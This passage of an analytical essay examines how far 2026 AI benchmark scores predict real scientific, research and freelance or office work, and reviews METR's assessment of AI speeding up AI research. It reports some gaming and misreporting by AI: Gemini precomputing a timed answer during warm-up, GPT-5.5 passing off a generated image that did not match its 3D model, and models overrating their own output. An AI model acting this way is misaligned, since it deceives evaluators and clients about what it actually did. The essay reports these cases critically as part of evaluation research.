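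OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from these records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, so a model with that score would play about as well as an average person.

### How the models of spring 2026 went wrong

No leading model scored above 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch, although The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described ARC-AGI-2 as already effectively saturated. Two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18% that spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their runs. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written solution to each game, and people then checked the findings.

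The most common error was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had seen that one key turned the container and another applied the paint. It never combined the two, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook the games for ones from their training data, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 misidentified a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. Models that made this error wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply.

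The third kind of error was winning a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions under the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

ARC Prize also found that the two models failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but didn't commit to it. These findings seemed to show that sustained work needs abilities that short tests leave out, but two months later OpenAI found that the harness was part of the problem.

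### What the harness threw away

OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% score on ARC-AGI-3 and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move.

The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record when the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Since one screen has 4,096 cells, the record could hold at most about 42 screens. A player that took 37 actions to finish the first level would start losing the record of that level soon after beginning the second.

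OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises the old part of the record instead of deleting it. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, closing roughly 70% of the gap with the average human tester. Its output fell to about a sixth of its earlier length.

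This result casts doubt on part of the earlier diagnosis. GPT-5.5 tended to find the right idea and then return to guesswork, as one would expect if its reasoning was discarded after every move. But lost reasoning can't explain all the errors, because Sol still scored below 40% with its memory intact. A longer memory also isn't always better. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, old turns contained mistakes that led to new ones, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 they contained what the model had learned about the game.

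ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use. Developers' settings differ, which makes comparisons less even, but Chollet considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. The comparison in The Decoder's headline is unsound because Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private games with the official harness, while Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with a different harness.

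### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it in both ways. The *standard harness* gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The *Provider Adapter* uses the developer's own features for managing memory, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for the semi-private games:

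| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning hardly affected the score with the adapter, but with the standard harness the score more than tripled between low and maximum effort. A likely reason is that a model without its earlier reasoning must work out the game again at every move, so it benefits from thinking longer each time. The score with no reasoning doesn't fit this explanation, since it is twice the score at low effort. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

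With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI even after models learned to solve the games. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

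OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, and a footnote disclosed that Astra had used a different harness. Many news sites repeated the comparison, including TNW, which later corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. When both models use the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. This reduces the gain from 92 points to 55, which is still very large for less than two months.

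The adapter's effect depends on the model, so the other 37 points do not measure a fixed benefit. Similar settings added 25 points to Sol's score on the public games. A stronger model probably has more useful reasoning to preserve.

### Does the adapter reveal ability or supply it?

OpenAI argues that the standard harness, by discarding the model's earlier reasoning, suppresses an ability the model already has. The company trains its models to work with that reasoning in view, and its products preserve it. Human testers could also remember their thoughts from one move to the next. On this view, a score from the standard harness reflects an unusual restriction as well as the model's ability.

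ARC Prize still thinks the standard score measures something useful. Its harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game but leaves the model to preserve what matters. Astra did this partly by inventing a compact notation. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", recorded a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Choosing what to write down is part of most long jobs, and the adapter takes over some of that work. The adapter also preserves reasoning that outsiders can't inspect, so they can't tell exactly what the model carries forward.

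A harness can supply the ability being tested. ARC Prize built one that replays human solutions and scores 100% on the public games. Another, listed on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, scores 95.3% with as much human knowledge of the games as its makers could build in. Neither score is much evidence of how a model would handle a new game.

Researchers at Duke University built a harness that lets a model search its past moves by writing Python code. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it on a variant of one game, but 0% both ways on another game. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper treats this as evidence that hand-built harnesses work on games their designers have seen but fail on unfamiliar ones.

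But the paper names three games that the harness builders worked with, and neither of these two is among them. The second game is also harder for people, since only two of 14 testers finished it, compared with six of 12 for the first. The contrast shows that a harness can make an enormous difference on one game and none on another, but it is weaker evidence that familiarity was the reason.

Unlike all of these, OpenAI's adapter contains nothing about the games, and it worked on nearly all of the 55 semi-private ones. It also didn't bring Sol close to a perfect score. Most of Astra's ability to learn the games must therefore come from the model, and the adapter seems mainly to stop the model from losing what it has learned. These results don't show how the model acquired that ability. OpenAI states that the changed settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but that applies to the harness,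 not the training data. Training on many similar games could also have raised both scores.

The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. ARC Prize predicted in its paper that developers would build the best general ideas from outside harnesses into their own products, as they had done with step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI launched Astra with an experimental Codex feature that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier record, much like the Duke harness. If features like this become standard, customers will consider them part of the model.

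Which score matters to someone choosing a model depends on how they will run it. The adapter score is more relevant to a company that uses the developer's own memory features. The standard test is closer to how a company works if it sends every model through the same simple interface so that it can change suppliers easily. Neither score covers a model with a full set of tools. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote a separate program for each problem it met in one maze game, including one that predicted the movements of patrolling guards. Human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together.

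### Why ARC Prize did not call the result AGI

OpenAI declared that Astra had begun the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), citing the 99.9% score. Its launch announcement quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. Kamradt's statement covers only these games, whereas ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

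ARC Prize called Astra a major advance but did not claim that it was AGI. When it launched the test, the foundation had said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have a narrow format, rules that never involve chance, and a definite way to win. Much real work has none of these features. In the online shop, for example, customers behave unpredictably and there is no defined point at which the business has been won.

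ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and Astra's 62.7% falls well short of that. That is demanding, since the average human tester would probably not get a perfect score either. The narrowness of the games is the stronger reason for caution, because it would apply even if Astra had scored 100% in both setups.

### How long the gap lasted

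Later models have nearly exhausted the test when they use their developers' own memory features. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports standard-harness scores for three of them, which the table compares with each model's best score on ARC Prize's leaderboard:

| Model | Standard harness | Best score listed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
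| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable by two points in the last column but trails it by 11 with the standard harness. The three models' best scores are close, but their standard scores span 31 points. A harness that makes models manage their own notes therefore still distinguishes between them, even though the games have become easy for all three.

The gap between leading models' static and interactive scores was large but short-lived. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1%. Just over five months later, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness. By comparison, it took almost 16 months for a model to pass 90% on ARC-AGI-2. The low interactive scores in April 2026 reflected the limits of that spring's models, and partly of their harness, rather than a lasting inability of models good at static puzzles to learn an unfamiliar game.

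The gap has not closed among less advanced models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September, scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% and 2.6%. The two models were about two points apart on the static puzzles and about 70 points apart on the interactive games. Different harnesses may account for some of that difference, because the leaderboard's summary table doesn't show which harness produced each score. The effect would have to be unusually large to account for all of it, since the adapter added 37 points for Astra.

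Software built for the games can also replace some of a model's general ability. Tufa Labs, a research company, won a mid-year prize with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python, according to ARC Prize (2026). In December, Faisal reports, the same company won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on the leaderboard. The two scores come from different sets of games, and the winning system was built for this kind of game, so the result doesn't suggest it could match Sonnet at repairing the online shop.

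## Does skill at science questions carry over to scientific work?

Players of an ARC-AGI-3 game aren't told the rules, but the game can always be won. A research project may have no solution, and the researcher often has to decide what would count as one. Even so, a model that outscores specialists on GPQA Diamond's graduate-level questions can seem able to do a good part of the specialists' work.

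Suppose a group of geneticists chooses, over other questions, to study whether a gene variant raises the risk of heart disease. They design a study, deciding which patients to compare with which healthy people and how many of each they need. They carry it out by taking samples, cleaning the data and fitting a statistical model. To interpret the results, they ask whether a difference in risk comes from the variant or from something else about its carriers. Finally, someone must judge whether the finding matters enough to justify a larger trial.

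A GPQA-style question might ask what share of people carry two copies of the variant if it makes up 10% of all copies of the gene. (The answer is 1% if people choose partners without regard to the variant.) That calculation is part of carrying out the study and takes a few minutes of a project that may last years. Other questions describe a result and ask what it implies. Answering them requires some interpretation, but the question writer has already assured the reader that the result is reliable.

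### Physics problems that take an expert a day

The best evidence that the ability carries over comes from physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to gravity. Without AI, a leading expert would need about a day or less for a typical problem, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer. Most contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed its conditions, so the answer was new but the method already existed.

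One problem concerns a fluid flowing over a flat plate. The agent must find the spacing of the main disturbances in the flow at a given height, which means setting up a simulation, running it, extracting the velocities and measuring the pattern. Agents could write and run programs for up to eight hours on most problems, and a program graded only the final numbers. Each agent went through the problems once with web search and once without:

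| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

With web search, Astra's solutions cost $2.33 each on average. The graders initially marked several more of them wrong, but the contributors then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's were right. Faulty answer keys may be common in this field, since *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also reports broken evaluations after experts regraded answers to leading physics benchmarks.

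Chandra and colleagues did not test the models on GPQA Diamond, but other testers' scores allow a rough comparison. Astra scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond and 98% on the research calculations. Gemini 3.6 Flash, an earlier version of the third model in the table, scored 93.4% on GPQA Diamond. If Gemini 3.8 Flash is no worse, it trails Astra by at most about three points on GPQA Diamond but by 30 points on the research calculations. A model with a high GPQA Diamond score may therefore be excellent or mediocre at this part of research.

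The weaker models' mistakes suggest why. One problem closely resembled a published calculation but used a four-dimensional spacetime instead of a five-dimensional one. With web search, Gemini and GLM both used the published formulas without adapting them. GLM also made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest, which largely explains why it did worse with web access than without. Not knowing the physics literature was less of an obstacle, since most scores barely changed when the agents could not look anything up.

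### Proofs of open problems

The results in mathematics are even more impressive. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Another AI proof, in percolation (the study of networks whose links are open or closed at random), shows that no infinite connected cluster exists at the critical density of open links in any dimension from two up. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), along with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

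Human experts had failed to solve these problems for decades, so the models can't have recalled the proofs from exam material. Chandra and colleagues note that in some cases the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical training. The models can invent long arguments that no human had found.

The proofs and the physics calculations both start from a precise statement and end in a result that others can check. People had also chosen the problems. Generations of mathematicians had decided that these conjectures were worth proving, and the physicists had picked calculations they knew could be done.

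An unreliable solver can also be useful when its answers are easy to check. Suppose an agent has a 1-in-200 chance of proving a certain theorem on each attempt. If a developer runs it 1,000 times, the chance of at least one proof is over 99%, and the proof checker will find it among the failures. If an agent proposed good research questions at the same rate, someone would have to read 1,000 proposals to find about five good ones. A published proof therefore shows that a model can solve a problem but, unlike a benchmark score, doesn't count the failed attempts.

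The difference between answering science questions and doing scientific work is clearest in physics. Agents now match world experts at concrete calculations, yet Chandra and colleagues report that agents working alone have not produced a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Calculation comes late in the process, after someone has built a theory, found a good question about it and put that question in a computable form. If the problem then proves too hard, a good researcher finds a simpler one that is equally interesting. In the team's experience, current agents are poor at making this switch, and the new problems they propose focus on details that people find dull.

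The team acknowledges that it can't quantify these impressions and that other physicists may have had different experiences. The lack of breakthroughs is also weak evidence on its own, because agents have been this good at physics for only a few months.

The one problem that Astra failed when it had web search was to find an equation that produces a given curve. No model found the intended answer. Chandra and colleagues kept the problem despite its slightly loose wording because researchers often have to work back from imprecise data to the physics behind them.

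A model can also reach correct numbers through a bad argument. *PHYRD* (2026) therefore examines the derivation as well as the result. In 63 problems the model must give a published derivation, and in 43 it must work out what follows when the theory's assumptions are changed. The failures included missing arguments and mistakes about the theory's structure as well as faulty algebra.

### Data that contain a trap

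In experimental science, the agent may not be able to trust the data it receives. OpenAI built GeneBench around this difficulty in April 2026. Li and Ho (2026) argue that earlier biology benchmarks mostly tested knowledge retrieval, routine procedures or a single step of an analysis. In GeneBench, the agent starts from raw data and must check their quality, choose a statistical model, estimate the quantity of interest, test whether the model fits and draw a conclusion.

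The data may contain a hidden confounder, which is something that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. The heart-disease study could easily have one. Suppose it covers 1,000 people in each of two regions, and the variant has no effect at all:

| Region | Carriers | Carriers who are ill | Non-carriers | Non-carriers who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 80 (20%) | 600 | 120 (20%) |
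| South | 100 | 5 (5%) | 900 | 45 (5%) |
| Both | 500 | 85 (17%) | 1,500 | 165 (11%) |

Within each region, carriers and non-carriers are equally likely to be ill. When the regions are combined, carriers seem to have a more than 50% higher risk, because the variant and the disease are both more common in the north. An agent that fits a standard model to the combined data will do the arithmetic correctly but reach a false conclusion. To avoid this, the agent has to suspect that region matters, even though the request doesn't mention region.

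GPT-5.5 Pro leads LLM Stats' *GeneBench* results page with 33.2%. When GeneBench appeared, the best models had been scoring above 90% on GPQA Diamond for months. However, the page lists only two models, and GPT-5.5 Pro is older than GPT-6 Astra, so the score may be a poor guide to what the newest models can do.

In June, OpenAI released a harder version, *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), which extends the tasks to more fields, including medicine. OpenAI says the benchmark has 129 problems in ten domains, and regards them as a test of whether AI can relieve a real bottleneck, because reading a genome has become cheap and some researchers now think that analysis limits progress more than data collection does. In one case study, from OpenAI's *A Genebench-Pro belsejében* (2026), the agent must judge whether a cancer drug's benefits would outweigh its risks in tumours where a DNA rearrangement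 has switched on the drug's target. The agent has to account for its uncertainty about the genetics when making the medical decision, whereas an exam question would cover only the genetics or only the decision.

### Experiments that run for hours

AI research is a good field for observing how agents do experiments, because all the work happens on a computer. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 36 tasks, such as speeding up a program or improving the training of a small model. Each task starts with a working but deliberately poor solution. The agent has between 2 and 12 hours to improve it, and a program scores the result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting solution and an expert's solution. Every model tried every task three times, for 756 runs in total.

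Claude Opus 4.7 came first with an average of 0.739. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Vals AI's GPQA Diamond table in September 2026, came fourth with 0.652. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.237 on average scores, but only 0.122 when the researchers counted each model's best run on each task. Much of the difference between models was therefore in how reliably they reached a good solution. Exam results are usually reported as a single average, which does not show this.

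The researchers also scored three parts of the work separately. On execution, which meant turning an idea into a program that ran correctly, all the models scored between 0.88 and 0.97. Scores varied more, from 0.47 to 0.61, on how quickly a model's choice of direction led to a strong solution. For graphics processor code, the average on this measure was only 0.37.

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually reached 84% of its eventual best score on its first evaluated attempt and improved little afterwards. GPT-5.5 started at 45% of its best and gained much more from later attempts, so the two finished close together. A user might prefer Gemini for a quick answer and GPT-5.5 when they have a day to spare.

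To test whether agents learned from their own experiments, the team stopped runs near the middle and restarted the agent with the same program but without its notes or memory. For six of the seven models, the next version was worse on average than when the agent kept its memory. The effect ranged from 0.04 for Opus 4.7 to 0.15 for LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, where most of the researchers work. Sometimes, though, agents did worse with their experience because they stuck to a wrong early conclusion.

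Lessons from one task could mislead an agent on another. Opus 4.7 had learned that storing earlier results saves time, and it spent six rounds applying this to inputs that rarely repeated. Gemini drew a worse lesson. On a task about speeding up a standard calculation, it worked out the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed run.

Only three of the 252 best solutions, or about 1%, counted as new methods. Li and colleagues conclude that current agents are closer to engineers who optimise a product than to independent researchers. The figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the tasks reward faster programs or better models rather than originality, so an agent can succeed by applying a known technique well. The study also does not report how often human experts would invent a new method under the same conditions. Claude Opus 4.8 made the initial classifications,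 which people then reviewed.

Some failures to find a better approach are easy to fix. When the researchers added a rule that made agents reconsider their approach after every five saved versions, one stopped refining its Python program and rewrote it in C, a much faster language. Its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. But rules developed on one type of task gave no clear benefit on unrelated types.

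*Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) looks at smaller judgements. Its benchmark, AARRI-Bench, is meant to show the gap between agents and research interns in AI. Researchers wrote the tasks by hand from difficulties in their daily work, focusing on things that are straightforward for people but hard for agents. This is a sensible way to find out what agents lack, but it makes low scores likely and cannot show how much of a research job the missing abilities affect. Chandra and colleagues, by contrast, kept problems that AI could solve.

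### Can AI automate AI research?

Safety decisions depend more on the answer to this question than on any other in this field. If AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. Developers therefore test whether their models can do AI research, but those tests have saturated, as GPQA Diamond has.

Anthropic could no longer rely on its autonomy tests for its February 2026 risk report because its models scored close to the maximum on them. It based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how poorly people answer such surveys.

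METR's November assessment of Anthropic drew on far more evidence. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, counts of code changes, and internal documents on research that AI had done by itself. They also held about 15 interviews. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the list at length. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

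The public part of METR's argument relies heavily on a benchmark trend. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having caused much of it. Infobae reports that METR put AI's share at about 80%, though the estimate is very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be advancing at about 1.2 times its old pace.

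The index measures how much the models improved, not whether people or AI did the research. Employees told METR that AI mostly speeds up the work by assisting people, although METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more. With AI assisting people, a company could double its pace while people still chose every important question.

METR also gives reasons why the trend could mislead in either direction. The index focuses on tasks that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. But the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

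Outsiders cannot reproduce the trend, because it depends on models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these finished training between July and October 2026. thezvi observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions to the roughly 100-page assessment make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster.

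Evidence about code is easier to obtain but harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. That is a large assumption, and Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. In the study of 700 software companies, coding agents increased the amount of code but did not significantly increase finished work.

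*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies that tested whether an agent can do research by itself, which none of the evidence above does. Each agent received the central question of a good but unpublished paper, and the people who wrote that paper judged the agent's work. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power. They did all the engineering without help, but their papers are the ones that reviewers rejected in the trial by Kapoor and colleagues. Two papers are a very small sample, and reviewers who have already answered a question may prefer their own approach. Even so, the agents failed at the research and not the programming, as the earlier evidence would predict.

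In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI answered the title question of their article *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* with the subtitle "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Their answer is compatible with METR's finding that AI has roughly doubled the pace at Anthropic, because AI can speed up researchers without replacing them.

A single yes or no answer also doesn't show which parts of the work have changed. Epoch AI has proposed dividing AI research into six categories and more than 60 tasks, with each task rated from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The list is a first attempt based on reading and brainstorming, and the ratings are the researchers' own judgements. But unlike a benchmark index, repeated ratings could show whether AI was taking over the choice of experiments or only doing more of the coding.

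### Length or a goal that can be checked

The length of a piece of research does not appear to be the main obstacle for agents. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for decades and solved physics problems that take an expert a day. They have more trouble proposing an interesting problem, which a good physicist might do over lunch, and completing the AARRI-Bench tasks, which research interns find straightforward.

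Whether someone can state the goal and check the result explains these cases better. It would also explain the "growing chasm" that Kapoor and colleagues see between verifiable and open-ended work. But it does not explain GeneBench, whose problems have stated goals and answers that testers can score. GeneBench is difficult because the agent cannot easily check its own work. A Lean proof with a gap produces an error message, and timing a program shows whether it is slow, but the combined figures for the heart-disease study look normal. Agents received no such feedback on most of the physics problems either, but those prompts supplied nearly everything that mattered, and the agents had no reason to suspect the data.

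The tests used different models, which weakens the comparison. The GeneBench score comes from the GPT-5.5 generation, and the physics scores come from GPT-6 Astra and its rivals. Newer models may have learned to look for hidden confounders, since developers can train this skill by planting confounders in artificial data. It is much harder to create similar practice for choosing a research question.

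GPQA Diamond is therefore most informative about research in which a person has already chosen the question and verified the data. First research projects used to be like this. Chandra and colleagues note that some of their 50 problems could once have served as projects for beginners, who would have learned the field's methods and obtained an original result. They now advise supervisors against assigning such problems unless everyone understands that the purpose is to learn, because an agent can produce the result for less than $3.

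## Does either kind of score predict professional work?

Clients and employers seldom supply a problem as complete as the ones in TheoPhysEval. A client may send a photograph, some measurements and a paragraph of instructions, then decide whether the result is worth paying for. Several groups have tested AI on work like this and had people judge the finished product, so we can check whether benchmark scores predict success at it.

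### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 real freelance projects. The projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Epoch AI's summary page, also titled *Remote Labor Index*, reports that the projects cover 23 fields and took professionals more than 6,000 hours. The average project therefore took about 25 hours and was worth $600.

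In one project, a client wants an engagement ring redrawn with a differently cut stone, as a 3D model and realistic pictures in two colours of gold. In another, the agent gets a scanned plan, site photos and measurements, and must deliver a clean floor plan, furniture layouts and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Human judges compare each result with the one a paid professional delivered. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

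The best agent managed 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* added three models in mid-2026:

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.3% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

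The Decoder reports a higher rate for Fable 5, 16.1%, but the difference is less than one project. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, which may do better.

Some of the increase probably came from the harness. The last three models could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent acted as a demanding client and sent poor work back. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is better evidence of a difference between models, because both had this setup. However, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, because Fable 5 costs more to run.

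Even the best results looked unprofessional in places. The center's researchers thought Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts but criticised its crude prongs, and they would not have accepted any of the three Fable 5 results they displayed. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce a good-looking picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture should have been based on was misshapen.

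That faked bathroom picture also shows why the researchers still pay human judges. To catch it, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes, and models are still poor at operating that kind of software. The researchers built an automated judge that opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. They tuned it to match the human verdicts on four earlier systems, then tried it on two newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human judges accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could track relative progress at much lower cost.

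The low automation rates were hard to predict from scores on other tests. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 70.9% on GDPval, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations, also measures the share of tasks on which the model's result is at least as good as a professional's. The same model matched professionals on only six of the 240 freelance projects.

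The two tests use a similar measure of success, so the gap of nearly 70 points must come mostly from the tasks and from how strictly people judged the work. OpenAI claimed expert-level performance only on "well-specified tasks". Many of the freelance projects also require film editing, 3D modelling or audio work, which a model can't do by writing a document. A firm that needs memos and spreadsheets would learn more from GDPval than from the Remote Labor Index, which would be more useful to an architect.

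The length of a project didn't predict failure either. When the researchers grouped the projects by how long they had taken the professionals, the models' success rates were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Current models can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The exact slope is uncertain because there were few successes, but METR's method depends on success falling clearly with length, which didn't happen on this mixture of work.

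### Office projects with scattered files

The AA-Briefcase benchmark, on which Claude Fable 5.1 beat GPT-6 Astra in September, is closer to office work. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes 91 tasks in four simulated multi-week projects, in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. The agent must produce a spreadsheet, presentation or memo using thousands of files, including emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts.

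Each result gets three kinds of grade. The first uses a rubric, or list of requirements, to check whether the agent followed instructions, found requirements hidden in the files and reached the right conclusions. The other two compare the result with another model's, one on the quality of the analysis and the other on presentation. Artificial Analysis combines the three into a rating similar to those used in chess.

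At launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest rubric score but satisfied every requirement on only 3% of the 91 tasks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that on 31 tasks, no model met even half of the requirements. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable documents, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but overlooked details that could be found only by combining several sources. A manager might not notice such an omission without reading the same files.

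The projects in AA-Briefcase are set over weeks, but the agent starts each task without its own earlier work, so it never has to fix in week five a spreadsheet it got wrong in week two. This makes the benchmark a poor test of staying consistent over a long project, though it is a good test of finding information in disorganized material.

By early December, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 1811 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 1796 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 1781. Sonnet's 30-point lead over Fable is larger than the margin of error on each rating, which is about 10 points. Yet Sonnet scores about ten percentage points lower than Fable on ARC-AGI-2, so a buyer choosing between the two by their puzzle scores would have picked the one that did worse on office work. These ratings only compare models with one another, so they don't show how often a manager would accept the leader's work.

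### Testing models on an employer's own tasks

Epoch AI tested directly whether agents' work would be accepted. In early 2026, its researcher Anson Ho chose tasks from Ho's own job and gave them to the best agents then available. The agents failed every task, though Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* recommends repeating such trials regularly because conventional benchmarks keep running into the same problems.

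*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version called the Epoch Automation Reports. In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Epoch AI explained at the time that each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

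Staff graded the results by hand, with rubrics that reflect what Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with an average of 65%. At the time, Astra led Fable 5.1 by 169 to 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

In November, Hong reported on their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which roughly tied at the top of the ECI. On real assignments from Epoch's own work, Astra got an average of 65% of each assignment right, while Fable got 82%. Astra's average was also no higher than its predecessor's in October, even though its ECI score was higher.

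None of the six models reached the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level when analysing a data centre. On the research tasks, models recycled existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, which would make it hard for them to improve a draft by reviewing it.

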